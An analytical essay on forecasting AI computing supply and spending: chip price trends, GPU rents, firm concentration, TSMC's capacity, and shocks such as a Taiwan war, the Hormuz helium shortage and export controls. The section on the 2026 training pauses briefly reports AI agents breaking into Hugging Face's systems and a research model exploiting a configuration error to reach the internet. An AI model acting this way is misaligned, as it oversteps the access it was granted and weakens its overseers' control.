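Chip performance per dollar is the closest of these quantities to the ones Farmer and Lafond studied. Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the total performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. It has improved by 49% a year since 2023. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016, which works out to about the same yearly rate over nine years.

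There isn't enough data to measure σ directly. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than the 2024 chips. These two changes imply a σ of 0.31. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also vary more from year to year, and the line they fitted gives 0.32 for a technology improving at this rate. With only two changes, the close agreement is partly luck, but 0.32 is a sensible working figure.

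With nine years of history and the correction for clustering, the central forecast is that a dollar in 2028 will buy 3.3 times as much performance as in 2025. The 95% band runs from about 0.7 to 16 times. Under this model, there is about a 7% chance that a dollar will buy no more than it did in 2025.

### How past trends broke

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and compute* found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, so a forecast that extended OpenAI's rate from 2020 to 2025 would have been about 66 times too high. The comparison is rough because OpenAI also counted systems that weren't language models, such as game-playing programs.

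The main problem was the cost of training. If chips improve by 49% a year, training compute can grow 11.5-fold a year only if spending grows nearly 8-fold. At that rate, a company that spent $1 million on its largest run would be spending about $28 billion five years later, so compute can grow this fast only while training runs are cheap.

With six yearly changes and a σ of 0.5, the random-walk model's corrected band after five years extends a factor of 45 on either side of the centre, which is too narrow to include the outcome. If the forecaster also allowed for having estimated σ from only six changes, the factor would be about 150. That band would have included the outcome, but it would have been too wide for almost anyone to plan with.

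The rise in memory prices in 2025 and 2026 was less unusual than it seemed to buyers used to falling prices. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, fell by an average of 36% a year with a σ of 0.38. With those numbers, the price should rise in about one year out of eight, so a single rise is weak evidence that the long decline has ended. A price that doubled within a year would be much stronger evidence, since the probability of that is less than one in 500 under the simple model.

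AI demand probably accounts for some of the rise. Epoch AI found that AI chip production in 2025 was limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory placed next to an AI chip's processor. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, faster than their computing power. The same few manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory and ordinary DRAM, so producing more for AI can leave them less capacity for everything else. This explains the direction of the change but not how much of it AI caused.

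*ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report, says that rents for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, fell in the first quarter of 2026, with the H100 and the newer B200 dropping to about 23% below their January prices. Rents began to recover unevenly in April and May. The H200's rent jumped in late May, temporarily fell by about 25% and then rose again. A forecaster who extended the first quarter's decline would have been wrong about the direction of rents by summer.

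Sources disagree about how much rents rose. The Russian report puts the increase since January at 54% for the H100 and 143% for the H200, while Asianet Newsable gives 35% and 160% from the same data. The Russian figures probably come from a different comparison. The lowest and highest of them, 9% and 143%, match the range Asianet gives for how far rents stood above what they would have been if each chip had lost value evenly over six years.

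聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites a different index, from the data company Silicon Data, in which the H100's rental price rose by about half, from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. The B200's rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80, far less than the 120% increase by late October that Asianet reports. The later date might explain some of the gap, but relying on either index alone would be risky.

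Strong demand is the most likely cause of higher rents. The world's stock of AI chips kept growing in 2026, and when price and quantity rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply. The available data don't show how much of that demand came from AI agents, ordinary business use or anything else. Not every customer paid more. 聯合新聞網 reports that customers who had signed fixed-price contracts two years earlier were paying less than the market price.

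### Price per token and price per task

AI companies usually charge for language models by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Customers care more about the cost of getting something done:

price per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

Suppose a customer can recognise a failed attempt and try again. A model that costs $10 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time then costs an average of $0.40 per completed task. A newer model costs only $4 per million tokens, but it works through problems at greater length, using 200,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeds 80% of the time. It costs an average of $1 per completed task. The price per task has risen by 150% even though the price per token has fallen by 60%.

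In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of reaching the same benchmark score at different dates. They found that this cost fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. They also noted that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. A company can therefore plan for a steep fall in the cost of repeating last year's work, but its costs may not fall if it always uses the best available model.

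Total spending can rise quickly even when prices fall. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate it would grow 4,000-fold in a year, so extrapolating the trend very far would be unreasonable.

### Checks to make before using a projection

1. Try another start date. Chip performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over three years, the slow rate gives an improvement of 1.2-fold, the full-period rate 3.3-fold and the fast rate 8-fold. Farmer and Lafond's results favor using the longest record available. But since their estimate of the drift uses only the first and last values, an unusual year at either end can distort it.

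2. Look for changes in what the series counts. Epoch AI has chip sales data from 2022 for Nvidia, from 2023 for Google and from 2024 for other designers. In the edition of January 2026, about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024 came from designers that were new to the count, so part of the growth that quarter was only better coverage. Prices have a similar problem. Epoch values Google's TPU chips at what Google pays its suppliers, which makes them look cheap next to Nvidia's, and plans to change this as Google sells more of them to outside customers.

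3. Work out when the trend would hit a physical limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that training runs were getting 1.4 times longer each year and could last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% range of 2026 to 2036. Epoch considers longer runs unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, 5-fold growth in training compute would become about 3.6-fold. After three years, the total would be 46 times the starting level instead of 125.

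4. Do the same for money. Epoch AI projected that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow to go further, and in a study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. A company's share of the world's chips is a firmer limit. If a company with a tenth of the world's computing power grew 5-fold a year while the total grew 3-fold, it would own all of it in about four and a half years. As Epoch AI notes, the leading AI companies would then depend on total chip production speeding up, when spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

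5. Widen the band if the horizon is longer than the record, if growth is much faster than in the technologies Farmer and Lafond tested, or if independent indexes disagree about the present level. It should also be wider when a single company's decision could move the total, as with the largest training run, or when a war or new export controls could cut off supply. A possible slowdown may justify lowering the bottom of the band before changing the centre. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth in new computing capacity has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

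## When a few companies make the trend

The width of a forecast's band should depend partly on how many companies decide the total. In December 2004, Microsoft paid its shareholders a one-time dividend of $24 billion, and growth in Americans' personal income jumped from 0.6% to 3.7%. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) gives this as an example of a national total that can't be understood without looking at a single company. AI spending is far more concentrated than the US economy, so one company's decision is likely to affect the total even more.

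### How concentration limits averaging

Suppose each company's growth typically differs from the forecast by σ, and the companies' surprises are unrelated. By Gabaix's result, the typical surprise in the total is

σ × √H

where H is the concentration index, the sum of the companies' squared shares. With 100 equal companies, H is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so surprises of 30% at each company become 3% in the total. With five equal companies, H is 0.2 and the typical surprise is about 13%.

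Adding small companies hardly steadies the total if a few giants remain. Gabaix calculates that an economy of a million equal firms, each varying by 12% a year, would vary by only 0.012%. If firm sizes are spread roughly as in the United States, a typical simulated economy varies by about 1.4%, more than 100 times as much.

Large firms aren't much steadier than small ones. The data Gabaix cites suggest that when one firm is 64 times bigger than another, its growth varies at least half as much. If the larger firm were a collection of independent small firms, its growth would vary only one-eighth as much. It probably varies more than that because the same managers and strategy affect all its parts.

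Companies' surprises are often related. If every pair has a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they move in lockstep, then

variance of the total = σ² × (H + ρ(1 − H))

The H term comes from each company's own surprises, and the other term comes from pairs of companies moving together. With five equal companies and a correlation of 0.5, the bracket is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and surprises of 30% at each company become about 23% in the total. With 100 companies and the same correlation, the figure is still 21%, so when companies move together, having more of them reduces the total's surprises only a little.

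Gabaix found correlations of only 0.02 to 0.07 among the growth rates of the 100 largest US firms, but those firms are in many different industries. Growth rates are probably much more correlated among companies that buy the same chips to sell similar services.

### Spending plans and chip ownership in 2026

The newest spending plans come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tracks capital spending at the four largest buyers of data centers. The table uses the midpoint where a company gave a range.

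| Company | Plan for 2026, in January | Plan for 2026, in October | Change | Share of October total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | +10% | 30% |
| Alphabet | $180 billion | $200 billion | +11% | 27% |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | Up to +21% | 23% |
| Meta | $125 billion | $140 billion | +12% | 19% |
| Total | $645 billion | $730 billion | About +13% | |

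The October shares give an H of 0.26, barely above the minimum of 0.25 for four companies. These figures include some non-AI spending, such as Amazon's on retail, but excluding it would hardly change H.

The typical revision for a single company was about 14%. If the four revisions had been unrelated, the total would typically have moved by about 7%, but it moved by 13% because every company revised its plan upward. One year isn't enough to measure a correlation, but it suggests that a forecaster should not assume the revisions are independent.

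Between July and October, the revisions did offset each other. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, while Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. The midpoint of the total fell by only 0.3%. Revisions can offset each other this way when the cause is late deliveries to one company, but not when it is a surge in demand for AI, which affects all the companies.

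Chip ownership is somewhat less concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners have a 71% share, which implies an H of at least 0.10. With a typical error of 30% in the forecast of each owner's purchases, the typical error for total purchases would be about 9.5% if the owners' errors were independent and 22% if their correlation were 0.5. The error in the installed total would be smaller because that total includes chips bought earlier. If it were on course to triple in a year, as it did in 2025, a 22% shortfall in purchases would leave it about 15% lower than expected.

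Counting owners can still understate the concentration, because several may be buying chips for the same customer. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power. OpenAI gets most of its supply from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, so if OpenAI ran short of money, all three could cut their chip orders.

### One supplier's caution

Chip supply limits even the largest buyers. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced chips. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capital spending stayed roughly flat after a jump in 2021 and fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as ChatGPT's success was pushing up its customers' spending. Because a new chip factory takes two to three years to build, Stratechery blames the shortage of AI chips in early 2026 on TSMC's earlier caution.

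C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said he was "very nervous" about investing $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, because it would be a disaster for TSMC if the demand wasn't real. He expected the money to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027.

In a shortage, the supplier's decision matters more than the buyers' plans. If buyers want 120 units and TSMC can make 100, buyers get 100 in total, even if one of them cuts its order by 15. A forecaster would therefore learn more from studying TSMC than from estimating each buyer's plans.

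Having one cautious supplier makes the next year or two easier to forecast, because the factories that will supply those years already exist or are under construction. Later years are harder to forecast because they depend on what TSMC's management chooses to build now, and management has become bolder. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), the company's capital budget for 2026 is now $60 billion to $64 billion, about 50% more than it spent in 2025. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way but considers it too early to give a budget for later years. Goldman Sachs forecasts capital spending of $85 billion in 2027 and UBS forecasts $90 billion, while the average in Bloomberg's survey of analysts is $75 billion.

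Stratechery's explanation is plausible but probably too simple. It relies heavily on statements by TSMC and its customers, and companies like to tell investors that demand exceeds supply. Memory, which other companies make, also limited AI chip production in 2025. TSMC can also get more from its existing factories. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reports that the company is converting equipment from an older generation of chips to a newer one. Even so, TSMC said in October that it still couldn't fully meet demand for the advanced packaging that AI chips need, despite expanding it substantially every year.

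### The training run that didn't get bigger

The size of the largest training run depends even more on single decisions, because it is a maximum rather than a sum. Each new GPT model from OpenAI used to take roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that to continue that pattern, GPT-5's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large collection of text, would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. That is twice Epoch's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run.

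Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released in February 2025. Epoch thinks this is because OpenAI had shifted its focus to post-training, the further training a model receives after pretraining. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI had been dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If he is right, OpenAI's disappointment with GPT-4.5 broke a pattern of rising training compute that had held for several generations of models.

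Rivals don't seem to have filled much of the gap. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a best guess, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no training run in 2025 used more compute than GPT-4.5. Grok 4, released that July, may be an exception.

OpenAI's total research compute still grew. Epoch AI cites projections that the company's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Extending the trend would have predicted that budget reasonably well, but it would have been badly wrong about the size of GPT-5's training run. Epoch also expected OpenAI's next flagship to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra has since come out, but Epoch's dashboard still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in November 2026, so that prediction remains unconfirmed.

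### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026. After its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Anthropic also paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks that summer.

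In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on October 1 after barring internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses mattered a great deal for questions about when OpenAI would finish its next model, but very little for world totals. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if all of it had sat idle for two weeks, the world would have lost about 0.5% of a year's use, and the number of installed chips would not have changed.

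If the record for the largest training run grows 5-fold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% lower than it would have been on a given date, and a two-month delay about 24% lower. OpenAI's new monitoring could last much longer than either pause. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If that applied to an entire training run, it would cause a one-time delay of about six weeks in the trend.

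### Can a few companies be easier to predict?

There is a good case that concentration makes AI spending easier to forecast. Four companies that publish their plans every quarter are easier to follow than thousands that publish nothing. They also sign contracts that are hard to escape. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's figure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September. In the formula, these plans and contracts mean a smaller σ, which can offset a larger H. If surprises are 14%, the size of the 2026 revisions, rather than 30%, the typical error in the total is only 14% even with perfect correlation.

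Competition may also reduce the error in the total. When chips are scarce, a rival can take the ones that a struggling company gives up, which makes ρ negative. With five equal companies and surprises of 30%, a correlation of −0.2 instead of zero lowers the typical error in the total from 13% to 6%. Gabaix found slightly positive correlations among large US firms, which is evidence against this effect in the economy as a whole, but it might still operate in a shortage of AI chips. Microsoft's cut and Meta's increase in October would fit, but there is no evidence that Meta received anything Microsoft had been waiting for.

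Relying on shared incentives is risky because they can also make all the companies stop at once. By October 2026, the companies were spending more cash than they generated. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined shortfall of $45.2 billion after investment in the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. The largest technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after the quarterly results.

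Much of the difference comes from lenders. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts the bonds that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued in the first nine months of 2026 at $218 billion. It cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data center owners could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their available cash. If borrowing became much more expensive, these companies would all have a reason to cut back in the same quarter. A forecaster should therefore use a fairly narrow band for the next few quarters, when contracts limit changes to spending plans, and a much wider one after that.

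### Which series bent

Growth in capital spending did not slow in 2026. Fitzgerald counts over $210 billion for the four companies in the third quarter, up 84% from a year earlier, and none of the training pauses visibly affected it. TSMC's investment growth accelerated after its cautious years. The four companies' free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion.

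The largest known training run, which depends most on individual companies' decisions, is the clearest candidate for a broken trend, although the trend may have continued in undisclosed runs. The totals have been tested only in a year of strong demand, and nobody yet knows how the same four companies would behave in a slump.

### When to treat a total as an event

A forecaster can decide whether a concentrated total is still trend-like by estimating how far one actor could move it:

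shift = the actor's share × the plausible change in its contribution × the part that others would not replace in time

If the shift is larger than the error acceptable for the decision, and the actor could plausibly make that change before the forecast's date, the forecaster should re-sort the question as event-like. When considering trouble at a lender or customer, the forecaster should count all the companies that depend on it as one actor. For a maximum, such as the largest training run, the shift is the gap between the largest run and the second largest.

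If Amazon, which accounts for 30% of the four companies' spending, cut its plan in half and its rivals replaced a third of the loss, the total would fall by 10%. That would hardly matter to a government that needs only the right power of ten, but it could ruin a supplier that had built its factory for the full amount. Total supply from about 2028 is event-like for anyone who needs a precise figure, because TSMC makes such a large share of the most advanced chips and replacing that share would take so long.

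SpaceX is a newer example. Finance.ua reports that it plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. If the other four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, which Fitzgerald considers likely, SpaceX's plan would bring the total to $1,278 billion. If SpaceX only repeated its 2026 spending, and no other company made up the difference, the total would be $1,088 billion, or 15% lower. A supplier that can tolerate an error of only 10% should forecast the four companies' spending from their trend and plans, then estimate the probability of SpaceX's expansion separately. If that probability is 60%, the average forecast would be about $1,200 billion, but the supplier should plan for the two possible totals because neither outcome would produce the average.

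## Wars, export controls and other outside shocks to computing supply

A forecaster can treat a war that stops chip deliveries as a separate event to add to the trend, as with SpaceX's spending plan. Wars are harder to account for because nobody announces them in advance, and the years used to estimate the trend may not include one.

### Adding a rare shock to a trend

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. The central forecast for five years from now is then 2.5⁵, or about 98 times today's level. Suppose also that this forecast has about a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of two of the actual level.

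The forecaster next needs a hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. At an illustrative 3% a year, the chance of the event within five years is

1 − 0.97⁵ = 14%

The last thing to estimate is the size of the shock. If a war stopped all chip production halfway through the five years and production hadn't restarted by the end, the total would stay at about 10 times today's level (2.5^2.5), a tenth of the central forecast.

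A forecaster can combine the trend with the chance of a shock by simulating 10,000 futures from the trend, dividing the result by ten in 1,400 of them, and looking at the whole set.

| Total after five years, as a multiple of today's | Trend alone | With a 14% chance of the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Level with a 5% chance of a lower outcome | 31 | 7.5 |
| Level with a 10% chance of a lower outcome | 40 | 14 |
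| Median | 98 | 85 |
| Level with a 10% chance of a higher outcome | 240 | 220 |
| Chance of less than 10 times today's level | 0.05% | 7% |

The median falls by 13%, which is small compared with the ordinary error of a factor of two. But the chance of ending below ten times today's level rises from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 14.

A single trend line doesn't show this risk. If the chance of a shock is 3% a year, there is an 81% chance of seven years without one, so a series that starts in 2019 may not include any. A symmetric band wide enough to give that 7% chance at the bottom would also raise the level with a 10% chance of being exceeded from 240 to about 730, even though the risk of war is no reason to expect more chips.

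The median is this stable only when the hazard rate is low. At 10% a year, the chance of a shock within five years is 41% and the median falls by half, to 49. Above about 13% a year, a shock within five years is more likely than not. The example also assumes that every shock comes halfway through the period, although the earlier a shock comes, the more damage it would do.

### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

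Taiwan is the most important case because, as Sempere notes, its manufacturers make almost all the chips used for the most advanced training. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on how such a war would affect AI forecasts, cites Manifold forecasts of a 22% chance that China invades by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance that it invades before 2030. These imply that if 2027 ends without an invasion, the chance of one over the next two years is 19%, or about 10% a year, which is more than three times the rate in the worked example.

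These figures could be too high or too low. Manifold's traders bet play money, and the essay's author, who claims no expertise on China, considers 22% a bit high and has bet against it. However, the invasion markets probably don't count blockades, which could stop chip shipments without damaging any factories, and other markets gave higher chances of a more limited conflict. A forecaster should therefore try several hazard rates, perhaps 3% and 10%, and treat blockade and invasion as separate shocks of different sizes.

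Estimates of the damage vary even more. The essay cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another prediction that the world's production of microprocessors would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". If growth in computing power stopped for 20 months and then resumed at 2.5-fold a year, the old trend would overestimate the total by a factor of 4.6. Under the 15-year estimate, the old trend would be useless for forecasting. Output would probably take longer than 20 months to recover, because other firms would have to build factories as well as match TSMC's technology, and a new chip factory takes two to three years to build.

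### War before transformative AI

The essay argues that a war with China could start before any conflict over AI, and for unrelated reasons. AI forecasts that include such a war usually assume it would be fought over AI. China is building invasion barges and practising landings with civilian ferries. Some observers think its military wants to be ready by 2027, and its leaders may expect slower growth and an ageing population to weaken their position later.

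This possibility mattered less when many forecasters expected AI to take off around 2027, since there was little time for an unrelated war. Some of the forecasters behind the *AI 2027* scenario now have median dates in the 2030s for AI far beyond human ability. If war and transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) each had a constant hazard rate, then

chance that war comes first = war's rate ÷ (war's rate + AI's rate)

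If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is about six and a half years. War has a 23% chance of coming first if its annual probability is 3%, and a 50% chance if it is 10%. These figures are rough because the two rates aren't independent. Progress in AI could affect whether and when China attacks. The argument is also much weaker for anyone who is confident that transformative AI will arrive before 2030.

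The essay says forecasters should state when they have left such shocks out and, ideally, estimate how likely the shocks are. A projection of computing power that assumes no war over Taiwan is useful, but readers will misuse it if the assumption isn't stated.

### Plants elsewhere and chips already installed

TSMC's factory in Arizona and Intel's chip production in the United States could make the shock smaller, depending on their share of world output. Suppose computing power would have grown 2.5-fold a year, reaching 6.25 times its starting level after two years. If a war removed 90% of new production, the total would reach only about 1.5 times that starting level. If plants elsewhere could supply 30% of the planned output instead of 10%, it would reach about 2.6 times.

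Those plants might not run normally, though. Much of TSMC's advantage reportedly comes from its engineers and knowledge that few people have, and most of these people would be in Taiwan. The essay also raises the possibility that China would try to disable American plants with cyberattacks.

Existing chips offer more reliable protection because data centers in other countries would keep running, although they might be unable to replace chips that failed. Developers could even do larger training runs for a while by moving chips from other work.

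It isn't clear which country would gain. China's own chip production would probably suffer less than Taiwan's, but China also depends on Taiwanese chips, and its factories aren't yet competitive. The United States would start with more chips and would almost certainly stop selling them to China. According to the essay, the American lead might survive, but this is uncertain because it depends on how quickly each country could increase its own production.

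### The Hormuz closure and the helium shortage

In 2026, a war cut off some of the world's helium supply, which chipmakers use to cool silicon wafers and find leaks in vacuum chambers, among other things. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf, to what it called hostile shipping. Qatar sends almost all its helium through the strait. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* puts Qatar's 2025 output at 63 million cubic metres out of about 190 million worldwide.

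The Strait of Hormuz partly reopened in June. World Oil's *Hormuz reopening gains momentum as tankers resume transit* (2026) reported that Qatari cargoes were moving again after a US-Iran agreement. The reopening didn't last. The timeline on hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026) lists a ceasefire collapse and a renewed US blockade. On December 1, IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* put visible traffic at 5.4 crossings a day, about 6% of normal.

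Other counts are higher. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) reports about 32 US-assisted crossings a day in late November, or 23% of the 138 vessels a day in 2025. IBTimes Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Latest* (2026) attributes the difference between counts mainly to many escorted ships switching off their tracking transponders. Traffic was far below normal by either count, but a forecaster who switched from the lower count to the higher one would see a recovery that hadn't happened.

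In March, Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reported that helium prices for immediate delivery had more than doubled. By October they had tripled, according to a former industry executive in CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. These prices overstate what most users paid, because most buy helium on long-term contracts. The price eased in at least one market while the strait was still restricted. The Chinese financial site 中金在线 put imported helium at 95 to 105 yuan per cubic metre in mid-October, 10 yuan less than at the start of the month, and at 90 to 95 yuan on November 30.

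But contracts didn't guarantee deliveries. In March, the supplier Airgas told one customer that it would provide at most half the usual amount of helium, with a surcharge. A laboratory at the University of Chicago received a similar offer and had to consider which of its magnets to give up. Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because Qatar had supplied nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026).

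No cheap replacement for helium appeared. A physicist quoted in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) said neon might cost 10,000 times as much. Companies in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore turned to American helium producers instead, US exports rose 70%, and some suppliers drew on reserves in underground salt caverns.

Chipmakers could also take helium from other users. They consume about a fifth of the world's supply, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*. If world supply fell from 100 units to 70 and chipmakers kept their full 20, everyone else would have 50 units instead of 80, a cut of about 38%. Small (2026) predicted in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* that chipmakers would outbid anyone. Even a tripled helium price would probably cost them much less than an idle factory.

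### Did computing supply leave its path?

In April, the research firm GlobalData warned that the shortage could slow memory production, delay new generations of chips and lengthen waits for AI servers (IT-Online, *Hormuz a tech chokepoint that heightens semiconductor, AI infrastructure risks*, 2026). By early November, a chemist interviewed by Marketplace had heard of no plants shutting down, and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix had said there was "almost no chance" that the shortage would affect it. Neither statement is strong evidence, since the chemist doesn't monitor factories and SK Hynix has reason to reassure its customers.

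Nvidia's revenue is a better check, because its chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. NVIDIA (2025) reported revenue of $57.0 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2025, four months before the war, and expected $65 billion for the next quarter. A forecaster could have used those results in three ways to project revenue a year ahead.

| Forecast from November 2025 | Revenue a year later | Actual revenue compared with forecast |
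|---|---|---|
| Repeat the past year's growth of 62% | $93 billion | 25% higher |
| Repeat the 14% quarterly growth in Nvidia's outlook | $96 billion | 20% higher |
| Repeat the latest quarterly growth of 22% | $126 billion | 8% lower |

The actual figure was $115.8 billion, within the range of these forecasts. A large loss of output would probably have shown up, but the uncertainty about which trend to extend could easily hide a loss of 5% or 10%. Revenue depends on prices as well as the number of chips. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecast $130 billion for the quarter ending in January 2027, so the company didn't expect a fall in the winter either.

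Nvidia's newest products arrived without any obvious delay. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, the fastest start for any product in Nvidia's history. AI spending held up too, with the four largest data center buyers raising their plans for 2026 by about 13% between January and October.

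A forecaster can separate the effect of the war from that of AI demand by looking at prices and quantities together. Helium prices rose while suppliers delivered less, which is what happens when supply falls. AI chip rents rose while supply grew, which suggests rising demand. Memory prices began rising in 2025, before the war, so the war can't have started that increase, though it may have added to it.

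It is too early to judge the effect of the lost helium, because reserves can cover a shortage until they run out. CBS News reports that American producers can't make up for the missing helium indefinitely, and that Qatar expects its damaged plant at Ras Laffan to take at least three years to return to full operation.

So far, the closure suggests that a forecaster should calculate the hazard rate by multiplying the chance of the event by the chance that it reduces computing supply. If wars that close the strait happened at a rate of 5% a year and one in ten of them seriously reduced chip output, the rate to use in the mixture would be 0.5% a year. The rate for a war over Taiwan would probably need little or no such reduction. Chipmakers could outbid hospitals and laboratories for helium, but no other industry has a supply of advanced AI chips that AI companies could buy.

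### Export controls

Export controls can greatly change one country's computing power while leaving the world total almost the same. Suppose TSMC can make 100 units of AI chips, Chinese buyers want 15 and buyers elsewhere want 105. If the US government bars sales to China, buyers elsewhere take all 100, so China loses its imports but world sales don't fall. If buyers elsewhere wanted only 85, the ban would reduce world sales from 100 to 85.

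2026 was much closer to the first case. Nvidia's $130 billion forecast is twice its outlook for the same quarter a year earlier, even though it includes no revenue from data center computing chips sold to China. The controls may still have cost Nvidia money, since it might have raised its prices further with Chinese buyers in the market. But a forecaster could have been completely wrong about Nvidia's sales to China and still have forecast its total revenue fairly well.

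A few officials can tighten or relax the export controls on China, so forecasting its computing power in two years is a more event-like question than forecasting the world's. The Taiwan essay suggests that the United States might loosen its controls as part of a settlement over the island. A forecaster should make one projection with the controls and one without, then give each scenario a probability. Smuggling also makes the starting level uncertain, because smuggled chips don't appear in official sales.

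An export control's effect in later years depends on what it bans. Suppose a ban on finished chips cuts China's yearly additions to a third, and its own manufacturers then increase output 2.5-fold a year. China would stay about 14 months behind its old path. A ban on the machines that make chips could also slow those manufacturers, in which case China would fall further behind every year.

### Level or growth rate?

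A forecaster can tell which kind of damage a shock has done by dividing each new value by what the old trend predicted for that date. Suppose a shock leaves chip output 30% below a trend of 2.5-fold growth a year. If growth then returns to its old rate, output stays at 70% of the trend. If growth slows to 1.6-fold a year, output falls to 63% of the trend after one quarter, 56% after two and 50% after three. If the ratio climbs back towards 100%, producers are making up the loss.

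Real data are noisier. If ordinary surprises are about 15% a quarter, the gap produced by those different growth rates takes about seven quarters to reach twice the typical accumulated surprise. Most planners can't wait that long, so they need to look at causes. A closed shipping route mainly affects the level of supply, because the factories and staff are still there when it reopens. Destroyed factories, scattered engineers and cancelled orders for new equipment are signs that growth will be slower for years.

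The closure of the Strait of Hormuz and damage to the Ras Laffan plant have cut Qatar's helium exports, removing a third of world supply. Qatar said the strikes on Ras Laffan had cut its yearly helium exports by 14% and that repairs could take up to five years. If the strait reopened fully, most of the lost supply could return, but about 5% of world supply would still be missing until Qatar finished the repairs.

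Chip companies, by contrast, kept investing. On March 24, less than four weeks into the war, SK Hynix placed a record $7.9 billion order for the machines that print the finest chip features. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring to $390 billion in October. If a shock has lowered output but companies are still investing on this scale, a forecaster should start from the new, lower level and keep the old growth rate.

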